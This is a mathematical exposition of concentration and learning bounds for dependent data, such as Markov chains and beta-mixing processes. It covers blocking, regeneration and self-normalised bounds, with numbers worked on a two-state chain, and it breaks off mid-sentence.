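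The inequalities of Hoeffding, McDiarmid and Pollard lose a factor of about 6 because they use only the range of a block average. They allow for a block of 110 steps that all have the same sign, although a typical block contains five or six runs of alternating sign. Mohri and Rostamizadeh lose the same factor in the complexity term when they go from block averages to single positions, because this discards the averaging within blocks. The remaining factor of about 2 comes from the union bound over the two families, which in effect gives each family only half the data.

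Shorter blocks would waste less, but the coupling has to succeed for all of the roughly 900 blocks at once, which requires a gap of more than 100 steps. The variance depends only on the sum of the correlations, and most of that sum comes from the first 20 steps or so.

Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance of the block averages, recovers most of the loss. With the same blocks and the same coupling term, it lowers the 95% guarantee from 0.14 to 0.059.

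| Method, two-state chain with 100,000 steps | 95% bound on the average of $f$ |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding, if the draws were independent | 0.0086 |
| Fan and colleagues, single function | 0.037 |
| Blocks with Bernstein | 0.059 |
| Blocks with Hoeffding | 0.14 |
| Lemma 5 of Antos and colleagues | 1.28 (vacuous) |

For a class of functions, Bousquet's inequality can take the place of Bernstein's. Suppose the functions have mean zero and $|f|\le b$, and let $s_k^2$ be the largest variance of any function's sum over one block. Let $Z_H$ be the supremum of the sums over the independent odd blocks. Each block sum is at most $kb$ in absolute value, so

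$$\Pr\Big(Z_H\ge\mathbb EZ_H+\sqrt{2vx}+\frac{kbx}3\Big)\le e^{-x},\qquad v=m s_k^2+2kb\,\mathbb EZ_H.$$

For the original path, the bound on the failure probability increases by $(m-1)\beta(k+1)$. The block length now multiplies only the terms containing $b$, while the main term contains the true variance of a block. *Nonparametric estimation of jump rates* (2019), a statistical study of Markov processes that move deterministically between random jumps, uses this approach, coupling the blocks and applying Talagrand's inequality separately to the odd and even families.

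*Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (Brock and Nagler, 2026) combines blocks with localisation. As a result, dependence enters its bound through two separate numbers. The first is a variance factor $K_\rho=1+2\sum_{j\ge1}\rho(j)$, where $\rho(j)$ is the largest correlation between a function of one observation and a function of another $j$ steps later. The second is the coupling length $k_\beta$, the smallest $k$ with $\frac nk\beta(k)\le\delta$. On the two-state chain, $K_\rho=19$, and $k_\beta=89$ at $\delta=0.05$.

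Their theorem allows the distribution to drift over time and the observations to carry unequal weights. In the plain case, with stationary data and equal weights, it bounds the excess risk by a multiple of $r^2\log^2(1/\delta)$ with probability at least $1-2\delta$. Apart from approximation error, $r$ has to satisfy

$$r^2\ge\frac{D}{n}\Big(K_\rho+k_\beta\min\{2,\,r/c\}\Big).$$

Here $D$ is essentially the logarithm of a covering number. The constant $c$ is positive if functions in the class that are close in mean square are also close everywhere, meaning $\|h-h'\|_{L_2}\ge c\,\|h-h'\|_\infty$. Functions near the best one are then close to it at every point, and so are their block sums. As $r$ shrinks, the term with $k_\beta$ becomes negligible, leaving $K_\rho D/n$. If $c=0$, as it may be for rich classes, the coupling length $k_\beta$ stays in the leading term. The theorem also assumes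 a bounded Lipschitz loss and a version of the variance condition.

### Choosing the block length

Long blocks leave few observations, and short ones make the coupling fail too often. If $\beta(k)$ is at most a constant times $e^{-bk}$, blocks of length of order $(\log n)/b$ make the probability that the coupling fails at most a negative power of $n$, and $m$ is then smaller than $n$ only by a logarithmic factor. On the two-state chain, a path a thousand times longer needs blocks of 171 steps instead of 110 to keep the same bound on this probability. For $\beta(k)\le\beta_0\exp(-bk^\kappa)$, Antos and colleagues balance the two terms of Lemma 5 by taking $k$ of order $(n\varepsilon^2/b)^{1/(1+\kappa)}$, which gives $\varepsilon^2$ of order $(\log n)^{1+1/\kappa}/n$.

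If mixing is only polynomial, with $\beta(k)=\beta_0k^{-r}$, keeping $m\beta(k)$ small requires $k$ to grow like $n^{1/(1+r)}$, which leaves about $n^{r/(1+r)}$ blocks. Mohri and Rostamizadeh use $\frac12n^{(2r+1)/(2r+4)}$ blocks in a bound for kernel classifiers. Its complexity term shrinks like $n^{-(r-1)/(2r+4)}$, so the bound converges only if $r>1$. At $r=4$, the rate is $n^{-1/4}$. They note that a better estimate of the kernel's size on the data would improve the bound.

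Yu obtained a sharper rate for very slow mixing. If the β-mixing coefficients decay slightly faster than $k^{-s}$, the supremum over a class with finite VC dimension shrinks like $n^{-s/(1+s)}$. This rate holds for $s$ up to 1, where it equals the usual $n^{-1/2}$. Under polynomial mixing, Lemma 5 of Antos and colleagues gives a polynomial rate at any fixed confidence level when $k$ is of order $n^{1/(1+r)}$. Their remark that the error bound would shrink only logarithmically in the sample size is therefore too pessimistic.

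To make any of these choices, the analyst must know how fast the β-mixing coefficients decay, which cannot be determined from one path. Suppose the two-state chain is half of a four-state chain, which crosses to the other half with probability $10^{-7}$ at each step. With probability 99%, a path of 100,000 steps stays in the half where it started and looks exactly like a path of the two-state chain. But $\beta(k)$ is close to ½ for every $k$ up to 100,000, so the coupling term is far above 1 and the block bound is vacuous. It should be vacuous here, because $f$ may have a quite different average in the other half.

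The rate must therefore come from knowledge of the process. For Markov chains, a bound on the mixing time is enough. Let $t$ be a number of steps after which the distributions from any two starting states are within ¼ of each other in total variation. Then, as in *Improved High-Probability Bounds for the Temporal Difference Learning Algorithm via Exponential Stability* (2023), $\beta(q)\le(1/4)^{\lfloor q/t\rfloor}$. The two-state chain has $t=14$, which is larger than its mixing time of 7 because $t$ compares two starting states with each other, not with $\mu$. An analyst who knew only $t$ would need blocks of 125 steps and have 400 of them instead of 454. Some Markov chains can also be cut at random times where the chain restarts, which makes the blocks exactly independent, so the bound needs no coupling term.

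### Spaced observations

Instead of blocks, one can split the path into $k$ interleaved subsequences, each taking every $k$-th step. Observations within a subsequence are $k$ steps apart, so Berbee's lemma couples them to independent observations, and the coupling fails with probability at most about $\frac nk\beta(k)$. If the average over the path is off by $\varepsilon$, the average over some subsequence is off by at least as much, so a union bound adds the failure probabilities of all $k$ subsequences. The bound on the total probability of a coupling failure is then about $n\beta(k)$, which is $k$ times the bound with blocks.

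On the two-state chain this requires a spacing of 156 steps to keep the penalty for dependence below 0.004, which leaves 641 observations per subsequence. Hoeffding's inequality then gives 0.17, slightly worse than the 0.14 from blocks. But this method is more convenient because the independent data are single observations rather than blocks, so any theorem for independent data applies without changes. Barrera and Gobet use this to carry over bounds for least-squares regression at a rate of roughly $(\log n)/n$, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ from the argument with McDiarmid's inequality. They don't need the path to be stationary.

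### Heavy tails and a neural network

Amorino and colleagues also use spaced observations, but they assume sub-Weibull tails instead of bounded functions, meaning that $\Pr(|Y|>y)\le2\exp(-(y/C)^\alpha)$ for some $C,\alpha>0$. Gaussian variables satisfy this with $\alpha=2$ and exponential ones with $\alpha=1$, and smaller values of $\alpha$ allow heavier tails.

The simple coupling argument fails for unbounded data, because a rare replacement can still change a sum a lot. Amorino and colleagues therefore use a coupling by Merlevède and Peligrad that bounds the average distance between an observation and its independent copy. If the data have four finite moments, the root mean square distance is at most a constant times $\beta^{1/4}$. To extend this bound from the data to functions of the data, they assume that a small change in an observation changes the value of every function in the class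 by a small amount on average.

Let $m$ be the number of observations in each subsequence and $g\approx n/m$ the spacing. The proof fixes one function $f_0$ and splits the supremum into three parts:

- the average of $f_0$ over the independent copies, which an inequality for sums of sub-Weibull variables bounds
- the largest difference between the averages of $f$ and $f_0$ over the copies, which generic chaining bounds
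- the error from replacing the observations by their copies, which Markov's inequality bounds.

In each subsequence these bounds fail with probability at most $e\cdot e^{-x}$, $2e^{-x}$ and $8e^{-x}$ respectively. Adding over the roughly $n/m$ subsequences, for $\alpha\le1$ and $x\ge2$, with probability at least $1-13\frac nm e^{-x}$,

$$\sup_f|\mu_n(f)-\mu(f)|\le C\Big[(1+\gamma_2)\sqrt{\frac xm}+(1+\gamma_\alpha)\frac{x^{1/\alpha}}m+\beta(g)^{1/4}e^x\Big].$$

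The functional $\gamma_\alpha$ is Talagrand's functional with $2^{k/\alpha}$ in place of $2^{k/2}$. The $\gamma_2$ term is the usual one for independent data, with effective sample size $m$. The $\gamma_\alpha$ term accounts for the heavy tails and matters less as $m$ grows. The factor $e^x$ in the coupling term comes from Markov's inequality. A smaller failure probability requires a larger $x$, which increases this factor, and only wider spacing can offset the increase.

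This makes the method demanding. Amorino and colleagues choose $x$ so that the failure probability is $13/m$, which makes $e^x$ equal to $n$. For the coupling term to be no larger than $1/\sqrt m$, the β-mixing coefficient must be at most $n^{-4}m^{-2}$. On the two-state chain that means a spacing of about 530 steps and $m\approx190$, even with the constants ignored. If $\beta(l)\le l^{-\zeta}$, the same requirement gives

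$$m=n^\eta,\qquad\eta=\frac{\zeta-4}{\zeta+2},$$

and so the theorem needs $\zeta>4$. At $\zeta=10$ the effective sample size is only $\sqrt n$, whereas blocks of bounded data would leave about $n^{10/11}$.

For regression with squared error, Amorino and colleagues take outcomes and predictions with Gaussian-type tails, whose squares have exponential tails, so $\alpha=1$. The excess risk of the empirical risk minimiser over the best predictor in the class is then at most

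$$C\Big(\gamma_2\sqrt{\frac{\log m}m}+\gamma_1\frac{\log m}m+\frac1{\sqrt m}\Big)$$

with probability at least $1-13/m$. A guarantee of this kind, which compares the chosen predictor with the best available one, is an *oracle inequality*. The proof does not localise, so it cannot give a fast rate.

Their main example is a neural network with one hidden layer,

$$f_\theta(x)=\sum_{j=1}^J\psi_j\,\sigma(\langle w_j,x\rangle),$$

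with $d$ inputs, a fixed number $J$ of hidden units, bounded weights, and a Lipschitz activation function with $\sigma(0)=0$. The network has $J(d+1)$ weights, so $\gamma_2$ is of order $\sqrt d$ and $\gamma_1$ of order $d$. With probability at least $1-13/m$, the excess risk is at most

$$C\Big(\sqrt{\frac{d\log m}m}+\frac{d\log m}m+\sqrt{\frac{\log d}m}\Big).$$

The term with $\log d$ comes from the coupling, because the distance between an input and its copy depends on the largest of $d$ coordinates, which typically grows like $\sqrt{\log d}$. With 10 inputs, 100,000 observations and $\zeta=10$, the term $\sqrt{d\log m/m}$ is 0.43 before multiplying by the unspecified constant $C$. The guarantee also covers only the exact minimiser of the empirical risk, and Amorino and colleagues acknowledge that training by back-propagation is a different procedure.

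## Cutting a Markov chain where it restarts

Blocks of fixed length are only approximately independent, so they have to be long. If a chain keeps returning to one state, we can instead cut it at each visit to that state. The chain's future after a visit has the same distribution whatever came before, so the stretches between visits are exactly independent and identically distributed.

The two-state chain has states A, where $f=+1$, and B, where $f=-1$. We cut the path after every visit to A. With probability 0.95 the next cycle is a single step at A. Otherwise it is a run of B's followed by one A, where the length of the run is geometric with mean 20 and mean square 780. The mean cycle length is therefore $0.95+0.05\cdot21=2$. The sum of $f$ over a cycle is 1 minus the number of B's, so it has mean zero and variance $0.05\cdot780-1=38$. A path of $n$ steps contains about $n/2$ cycles, so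 the variance of its sum is about $38n/2=19n$, which matches the earlier result from adding up correlations.

The same calculation works for other chains. Let $T$ be the length of a cycle and $S(f)$ the sum of $f$ over it. The mean of $S(f)$ is $\mathbb E[T]\,\mu(f)$. If $\mu(f)=0$, the variance of the sum of $f$ over a path, divided by the path's length, approaches $\mathrm{Var}\,S(f)/\mathbb E[T]$ as the path grows.

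### A coin toss that restarts the chain

On a continuous state space, a chain may never return to exactly the same point. Nummelin, and independently Athreya and Ney, found a way round this in 1978. Their *minorisation condition* asks for a set $C$ that the chain can reach from anywhere, a probability distribution $\nu$ and a number $\theta>0$ such that

$$P(x,B)\ge\theta\,\nu(B)\qquad\text{for every }x\in C\text{ and every set }B.$$

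So from every state in $C$, at least a share $\theta$ of the transition probability is the same. At each visit to $C$, we toss a coin that succeeds with probability $\theta$. After a success, we draw the next state from $\nu$. After a failure, we draw it from what remains, $(P(x,\cdot)-\theta\nu)/(1-\theta)$. Averaged over the coin toss, the next state has distribution $P(x,\cdot)$, so the path has the same distribution as before. After a success, the chain's future is independent of its past, and the times of these successes are called *regeneration times*.

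The two-state chain fits this scheme in a second way, because it is also the stay-or-redraw chain, which keeps its state with probability 0.9 and otherwise redraws it from $\mu$. Here $C$ is the whole space, $\theta=0.1$ and $\nu=\mu$. Each cycle repeats one value for a geometric number of steps $T$ with mean 10. The sum over a cycle has variance $\mathbb E T^2=190$, and dividing by the mean cycle length gives $190/10=19$ again.

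Many chains satisfy the condition only for the $m$-step transition probabilities $P^m$, with some $m>1$. A successful coin toss then fixes the distribution of the state $m$ steps later, and the states in between depend on both that state and the state at the time of the toss. Neighbouring cycles are therefore dependent, but cycles further apart are independent.

Exponential bounds also require long cycles to be rare. *Rademacher complexity for Markov chains* (Bertail and Portier, 2018) notes that the cycle length has an exponential moment exactly when the chain is geometrically ergodic. The wait for the first regeneration depends on the starting state and needs a separate assumption. *Concentration inequality for U-statistics of order two for uniformly ergodic Markov chains* (Duchemin, De Castro and Lacour, 2020) proves that both the first wait and the cycle length have exponential tails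 if the chain has a finite mixing time.

Although the cycles are exactly independent, neither Bousquet's inequality nor Klein and Rio's applies, because the sum over a cycle can be as large as $aT$ when $|f|\le a$, and $T$ has no upper limit. The number of cycles in $n$ steps is also random and depends on the cycles.

### Talagrand's inequality for unbounded functions

Adamczak (2007), in *A tail inequality for suprema of unbounded empirical processes*, handled the unbounded sums by first proving an inequality for independent data. The $\psi_\alpha$ norm of a random variable $Y$ is the smallest $c$ for which $\mathbb E\exp\big((|Y|/c)^\alpha\big)\le2$. If this norm is finite, $Y$ has sub-Weibull tails with exponent $\alpha$.

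Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be independent, let $\mathcal F$ be a countable class of functions with $\mathbb Ef(X_i)=0$, and let $F_i=\sup_f|f(X_i)|$ have a finite $\psi_\alpha$ norm for some $\alpha\in(0,1]$. Write $v$ for the largest variance of any one function's sum. Adamczak's Theorem 4 says that for every $\eta\in(0,1)$ there is a constant $C$, depending only on $\alpha$ and $\eta$, such that for all $t\ge0$

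$$\Pr\big(Z\ge(1+\eta)\,\mathbb EZ+t\big)\le\exp\Big(-\frac{t^2}{2(1+\eta)v}\Big)+3\exp\Big(-\Big(\frac{t}{C\,\|\max_iF_i\|_{\psi_\alpha}}\Big)^{\alpha}\Big).$$

The same bound holds for the probability that $Z\le(1-\eta)\,\mathbb EZ-t$.

The proof truncates at $\rho=8\,\mathbb E\max_iF_i$, splitting each $f$ into a part that equals $f$ where every function in the class is at most $\rho$ in absolute value, and a remainder that equals $f$ elsewhere. The truncated parts are bounded, so Klein and Rio's inequality applies to them. The variance factor in that inequality contains a multiple of $\rho\,\mathbb EZ$, and the extra allowance $\eta\,\mathbb EZ$ moves this term from the Gaussian part of the bound to the exponential part.

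By Markov's inequality, with probability at least $\frac78$ no observation exceeds $\rho$, and then every remainder sum is zero. The Hoffmann-Jørgensen inequality therefore bounds the expected supremum of the remainders by $8\,\mathbb E\max_iF_i$. A theorem of Ledoux and Talagrand then bounds the $\psi_\alpha$ norm of that supremum by a constant times its mean plus $\|\max_iF_i\|_{\psi_\alpha}$, which gives the last term in the theorem.

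Adamczak shows that, even for a single function, the norm of the largest $F_i$ cannot be replaced by the largest of the individual norms, which does not grow with $n$. Let each observation be $+r$ or $-r$ with probability $e^{-r}/2$ each, and 0 otherwise. Its $\psi_1$ norm is at most 1 for every $r$. Take about $e^r/r^2$ observations, so that the variance of their sum is about 1. With the replacement, the inequality would make the probability of a sum of size $r$ exponentially small in $r$. But some observation is nonzero with probability about $1/r^2$, and the sum then reaches size $r$ at least half the time.

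By Pisier's inequality, the norm of the maximum is at most of order $(\log n)^{1/\alpha}$ times the largest individual norm. Cycle sums have $\alpha=1$, so the bound for Markov chains includes a factor of $\log n$.

### Adamczak's theorem for Markov chains

Theorem 7 of Adamczak's paper treats each cycle as one observation. It assumes that:

- the minorisation condition holds with $m=1$, and the chain has a stationary distribution $\mu$
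- the first waiting time and the later cycle lengths have $\psi_1$ norm at most $\tau$
- the class is countable, with $|f|\le a$ and $\mu(f)=0$ for every $f$.

Let $\sigma^2=\sup_f\mathrm{Var}\,S(f)/\mathbb ET$, the asymptotic counterpart of the weak variance. There is then a universal constant $K$ such that for all $t\ge1$

$$\Pr\big(Z\ge K\,\mathbb EZ+t\big)\le K\exp\Big(-\frac1K\min\Big\{\frac{t^2}{n\sigma^2},\;\frac{t\,\mathbb ET}{\tau^3a\log n}\Big\}\Big).$$

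The path consists of an initial piece, $N$ complete cycles and an unfinished cycle. The initial and unfinished pieces contribute at most $a$ times their lengths, which have exponential tails. Bernstein's inequality, applied to the cycle lengths, shows that $N$ exceeds $3n/\mathbb ET$ with exponentially small probability. When $N$ is at most $3n/\mathbb ET$, the sum over the complete cycles is one of the partial sums over the first $3n/\mathbb ET$ cycles. Montgomery-Smith's maximal inequality bounds the probability that any of these partial sums exceeds a given level by a constant times the probability that the full sum exceeds a constant fraction of that level. The full sum contains a fixed number of independent cycles, so Theorem 4 applies to it.

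This gives a bound in terms of the expected supremum over $3n/\mathbb ET$ cycles, which we then compare with $\mathbb EZ$. With high probability the path contains at least $n/(4\,\mathbb ET)$ complete cycles. Since $3n/\mathbb ET$ is twelve times this number, the expected supremum over $3n/\mathbb ET$ cycles is at most twelve times as large as the one over $n/(4\,\mathbb ET)$ cycles. The comparison leaves a remainder of order $\tau^3a/\mathbb ET$, which is why $\tau^3$ appears in the theorem. For a single function, Adamczak's Theorem 6 has $\tau^2$ and no factor $1/\mathbb ET$.

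The bound depends on where one cuts the path, even though $\sigma^2$ does not:

| Two-state chain, 100,000 steps | Cut after each visit to A | Cut at each redraw |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cycle length | 2 | 10 |
| Variance of the cycle sum | 38 | 190 |
| Variance per step, $\sigma^2$ | 19 | 19 |
| $\tau$ (for a path that starts at A) | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| $\tau^3\log n/\mathbb ET$ | 50,300 | 8,500 |

Adamczak gives no value for $K$, so suppose it is 1. If we cut at visits to A, the exponent is below 2 even for $t=100{,}000$, the largest value the sum can take, so Theorem 7 gives no useful bound at 95% confidence. If we cut at redraws, the 95% allowance on the average of $f$ is 0.26, compared with 0.024 from the Gaussian term alone. The Gaussian term has the right variance, but it determines the 95% allowance only beyond about 25 million steps.

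### Which losses are necessary

Compared with Bousquet's inequality for independent data, Theorem 7 has a constant $K$ in front of $\mathbb EZ$ and a factor $\log n$ in the tail, and it applies only when $m=1$.

Adamczak proved that the factor $\log n$ is necessary under these assumptions. His example is a chain with a home state and infinitely many loops. From home, the chain chooses a loop of length $l$ with probability proportional to $e^{-l}$, chooses a sign by a fair coin toss, and travels round the loop back home. Let $f$ equal the sign on loops of length at least $r$ and 0 elsewhere, and run the chain for about $e^r/r^2$ steps. The sum of $f$ has variance of order 1, but with probability of order $1/r^2$ the path includes a loop that brings the sum to at least $r$. Since $\log n$ is about $r$, a tail bound with $(\log n)^\beta$ in place of $\log n$ would make this probability at most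 about $e^{-cr^{1-\beta}}$. For $\beta<1$ and large $r$, this is a contradiction because $e^{-cr^{1-\beta}}$ is smaller than $1/r^2$.

This chain is geometrically ergodic but has no finite mixing time, because once it enters a long loop it stays there for a long time. For chains with a finite mixing time, Samson had already proved an inequality for suprema in 2000, without the $\log n$ and with concentration on both sides of $\mathbb EZ$. But its variance term is larger, because it sums $\mathbb E\sup_ff(X_i)^2$ over the observations. Even for a single function, this term can be far larger than the true variance. If the chain has finitely many loops and $f=\pm1$ sums to zero round each of them, the sum of $f$ over the path stays bounded, but Samson's variance term is still $n$.

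The constant in front of $\mathbb EZ$ can be close to 1. Adamczak and Bednorz (2012), in *Exponential Concentration Inequalities for Additive Functionals of Markov Chains*, assume $m=1$ and a *drift condition*: some function $V\ge1$ decreases on average by a fixed fraction at each step outside $C$, and its expected value one step ahead is bounded on $C$. For every $\eta\in(0,1)$ they bound the probability that $Z\ge(1+\eta)\,\mathbb EZ+t$ by

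$$\exp\Big(-\frac{t^2}{2(1+\eta)n\sigma^2}\Big)$$

plus terms that decay exponentially in $n$, in $t/\log n$ and in a power of $t$. The Gaussian term is therefore nearly as good as the limiting distribution allows. The functions may also be unbounded, growing like a power of $\log V$. The formulas for the other constants are explicit, but Adamczak and Bednorz found that the resulting bounds were not good enough for algorithmic practice, mainly because of how they depend on $\theta$.

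For a single bounded function, Lemańczyk (2018), in *General Bernstein-like inequality for additive functionals of Markov chains*, removed the restriction to $m=1$. Adamczak's Theorem 6 already allowed $m>1$, but it treated the odd and even cycles separately and so lost the correlation between neighbours. Lemańczyk's proof keeps it. For every geometrically ergodic chain started at $x$ and every $f$ with $\mu(f)=0$,

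$$\Pr\Big(\Big|\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}f(X_i)\Big|>t\Big)\le K\exp\Big(-\frac{t^2}{32\,n\sigma_f^2+\tau\,t\,\|f\|_\infty\log n}\Big),$$

where $\sigma_f^2$ is the asymptotic variance of $f$, and $K$ and $\tau$ now depend on $x$ and the transition probabilities. No inequality of this form can replace $\sigma_f^2$ by something smaller than a constant multiple of it.

For suprema with $m>1$, the obstacle is that Adamczak's comparison between cycles and $\mathbb EZ$ uses independent cycles. Bertail and Portier suggest splitting the cycles into odd and even ones, which still bounds $Z$ in terms of the expected supremum over cycles.

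### One random sign for each cycle

Bertail and Portier bound the expected supremum itself, by symmetrising over cycles. With $S_k(f)$ for the sum over cycle $k$, their *block Rademacher complexity* is

$$R_B(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big|\sum_{k=1}^n\varepsilon_kS_k(f)\Big|.$$

The sum has $n$ cycles, although the path contains only about $n/\mathbb ET$, because $n$ is the only certain limit on their number. For $m=1$ and functions with $\mu(f)=0$ and $|f|\le U$, they show that

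$$\mathbb EZ\le4R_B(\mathcal F)+2U\big(\mathbb ET_1+\mathbb ET\big),$$

where $T_1$ is the wait for the first regeneration. The cycles are independent, so symmetrisation works as it did for fixed-length blocks.

On the two-state chain, $\mathbb EZ$ is about 1,100. Cutting at A and using one random sign per cycle gives an $R_B$ of about 1,560 and a bound of 6,200. This bound is valid, unlike the one from single observations, but it is 5.7 times $\mathbb EZ$. Symmetrisation and the random number of cycles account for a factor of 4, and the remaining $\sqrt2$ comes from allowing for 100,000 cycles when the path has about 50,000.

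Bounding $R_B$ for a rich class requires covering numbers for the class of cycle sums $S(f)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $S(f)^2$ is at most $T$ times the sum of $f^2$ over the cycle. Two functions therefore have close cycle sums if they are close in mean square, with longer cycles given more weight. The covering numbers of the class of cycle sums are then at most those of $\mathcal F$, once the radius is scaled by the root mean square of $T$.

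Suppose now that $|f|\le1$, that the covering numbers at radius $u$ are at most $Cu^{-d}$ under every distribution, and that $\mathbb ES(f)^2\le s^2$ for every $f$. Bertail and Portier discard cycles longer than some $L\ge s$ and obtain, for a universal constant $M$,

$$R_B(\mathcal F)\le M\Big[dL\log\frac{CL}s+\sqrt{d\,n\,s^2\log\frac{CL}s}\Big]+n\,\mathbb E\big[T\mathbf 1_{\{T>L\}}\big].$$

If cycle lengths have an exponential moment, taking $L$ of order $\log n$ makes the last term negligible, and the bound grows like $\sqrt{n\log\log n}$. If $T$ has only a finite $p$-th moment with $p>2$, taking $L=n^{1/p}$ gives a bound that grows like $\sqrt{n\log n}$.

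Bertail and Portier apply this to the random-walk Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which simulates a Markov chain to sample from a distribution that is hard to draw from directly. They bound the error in estimating the end points of Bayesian credible intervals from its output. Their method also applies to density estimation, where the estimate at a point is an average over the data of a bump of width $h$ centred there. For independent data in $k$ dimensions, each bump has variance of order $h^k$. In a Markov chain, a long cycle can stay near one point, which can increase the error by a factor of up to $\sqrt{\log n}$. The factor disappears if, for some $p>2$, the expected $p$-th power of the wait for regeneration, multiplied by the stationary density, is bounded over starting points.

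For threshold functions, Banerjee, Lei and Mehrotra (2026), in *Nonparametric Multi Change Point Detection for Markov Chains via Adaptive Clustering*, combine this complexity bound with regeneration into a counterpart of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. For a chain on $[0,1]$ whose cycle length has an exponential moment,

$$\Pr(Z/n>u)\le\kappa\exp\Big(-\frac{\kappa nu^2}{\log n}\Big),$$

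with $\kappa$ depending on the cycle lengths. Here the $\log n$ divides the whole exponent, whereas in Adamczak's theorem it affects only large deviations, so this version is simpler but weaker for small $u$. A version that exploits the small variance of thresholds near the ends of the distribution remains an open problem.

### A bound computed from the observed cycles

An analyst can seldom evaluate the bounds so far, because they contain $\tau$, the β-mixing coefficients or the eigenvalue $\lambda$, which are usually unknown. Banerjee and Alquier (2026), in *Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence*, use the cycle lengths in the data instead. They assume that the analyst can see where each cycle ends and that the cycles are independent and identically distributed with a finite mean length. The process need not be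 a Markov chain. In one of their examples, customers arrive at random and each needs two time slots of service. The queue length alone is not Markovian, because its next value also depends on how much service the current customer has had, but the process restarts whenever the queue is empty.

Let $f$ take values in $[0,1]$, let $D$ be the total length of the completed cycles, and let $\hat\mu(f)$ be the average of $f$ over them. Fix a cut-off $u\le n$ and a failure probability $\delta$ in advance. Let $H$ be the sum of $T_j^2$ over completed cycles no longer than $u$, let $W$ be the total length of the longer ones, and let $M$ be the number of completed cycles plus one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that at least one cycle is complete,

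$$|\mu(f)-\hat\mu(f)|\le\frac{3\sqrt{H\ell}+2u(\ell+1)+W+M\,b(u)}D,$$

where $\ell=\log(J/\delta)$ with $J=2(1+\lceil\log_2(n/u)\rceil)$. The only quantity that the analyst cannot observe is $b(u)=\mathbb E[T\mathbf 1_{\{T>u\}}]$.

The proof relies on the fact that a centred cycle sum $S_j(f)-T_j\mu(f)$ is never larger than $T_j$ in absolute value. Let $Y_j$ be this sum, or its negative, replaced by 0 if the cycle is longer than $u$. Its mean is at most $b(u)$. For $0<s<1/u$, each factor in the product

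$$\prod_j\frac{1+sY_j}{1+s\,b(u)}$$

is therefore positive and has mean at most 1 given the earlier cycles. The mean of the product stays at most 1 if we stop at the first cycle that ends after time $n$. (Stopping at the last completed cycle would not be legitimate, because we only learn that it was the last by looking at the next one.) By Markov's inequality, the product is then at most $2/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta/2$. Taking logarithms, and using that $\log(1+sY_j)$ is at least $sY_j$ minus roughly $s^2T_j^2/2$, bounds the sum of the $Y_j$ in terms of observed squared lengths. A union bound over both signs and a grid of values of $s$ then lets the data choose $s$.

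For 100,000 steps of the two-state chain, cut at visits to A, $H$ is about 2.1 million. With $u=200$, the 95% bound on the average of the $\pm1$-valued $f$ is 0.27. If the analyst had guessed the best $s$ in advance, a finer form of the inequality would give 0.088. Fixed-length blocks with Bernstein's inequality gave 0.059, but that calculation used the β-mixing coefficients. The unobservable term adds only 0.0004.

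That small value depends on the chain really having two states. In the four-state chain of the previous section, which almost never leaves the half where it started, A has stationary probability ¼, so the mean time between visits to A is 4. The observed cycles still average 2. Extremely rare, long excursions account for nearly all of the difference, so $b(200)$ is about 2 and the term $M\,b(u)/D$ is about 1. This makes the bound vacuous, which cannot be seen from the data.

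Whether one can neglect the unobservable term therefore depends on the tail of the cycle length $T$. If the tail is exponential and $u$ is of order $\log n$, the term is of order $(\log n)/n$, much smaller than the main term of order $1/\sqrt n$. If $\Pr(T>t)$ decays like $t^{-\alpha}$ with $1<\alpha<2$, the whole bound shrinks only like $n^{-(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$, and the term is of the same order as the rest.

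For learning, it helps that $b(u)$ does not depend on $f$. Banerjee and Alquier extend the bound to *PAC-Bayes* form, which covers randomised predictors. The extended bound holds simultaneously for every probability distribution $\rho$ over the function class, with $\log(1/\delta)$ increased by the relative entropy of $\rho$ to a starting distribution that the analyst fixes in advance. (With $N$ functions and a uniform starting distribution, the increase for a single function is $\log N$, as in a union bound.) The distribution that minimises the observable part gives each function a weight that decreases exponentially with its total loss over the completed cycles. If the tails are exponential and the starting distribution gives functions within $\varepsilon$ of the best risk probability at least a constant times $\varepsilon^d$, the expected excess risk is of order $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$, the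 same as for independent data. The procedure does not require knowledge of the tails.

Banerjee and Alquier also show that the dependence on cycle length cannot be improved. Let $\bar m$ be the mean cycle length, and suppose that $\mathbb ET^{2+\varepsilon}\le C\bar m^{2+\varepsilon}$ for some $\varepsilon>0$. At any fixed confidence level above 62.5%, and for $n$ large enough compared with $\bar m$, the worst-case error of the best estimator lies between $\frac1{16\sqrt2}\sqrt{\bar m/n}$ and a constant times $\sqrt{\bar m/n}$. The lower bound holds even for an estimator that uses the values of $\bar m$, $C$ and $\varepsilon$. The error grows with $\bar m$ because a process can draw a value, repeat it for $\bar m$ steps and then draw again, so that $n$ steps contain only $n/\bar m$ independent draws.

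The mean block length does not determine the accuracy for a particular chain. For the two-state chain, it is 2 when we cut at visits to A and 10 when we cut at redraws, but the effective sample size is $n/19$ either way. The ratio $\mathbb ET^2/\mathbb ET$ is a better guide, at 21 for visits to A and 19 for redraws.

If cycles come from coin tosses, the analyst also has to recover the tosses. Given a move from $x\in C$ to $y$, the toss succeeded with probability $\theta\nu(y)/P(x,y)$, so the analyst can simulate it afterwards only if the transition probabilities are known. On the two-state chain, a switch is always a redraw, and a step that stays in the same state is a redraw with probability $1/19$. Bertail and Portier suggest estimating the transition density and looking for a region where it is bounded below, but then the guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is.

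Regeneration also requires the function to be the same at every step. If the function changes with time, the sum over a cycle depends on when the cycle starts, and hence on the lengths of the earlier cycles. Duchemin and colleagues ran into this problem with sums over pairs of observations whose weights depend on their positions. Instead of using cycles, they used an inequality for time-dependent functions based on the chain's spectral gap, which requires a mild condition on the starting distribution.

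## Concentration for functions of a whole Markov path

Blocks and regeneration split the path into independent pieces. Another approach keeps the path whole and treats the supremum as a single function $g(X_1,\dots,X_n)$ of all its states, as McDiarmid's inequality does for independent data. That inequality assumes only that changing observation $i$ alone changes $g$ by at most $c_i$. On a Markov path, changing the state at time $i$ also changes the distribution of every later state, and the proof has to account for this.

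### Two copies of the path

McDiarmid's proof follows the forecast $M_i$ of $g$ after $i$ observations, and uses independence only to bound the range of each revision $D_i=M_i-M_{i-1}$ given the past. On a Markov path, that range is the largest difference, over pairs of states $a$ and $b$, between

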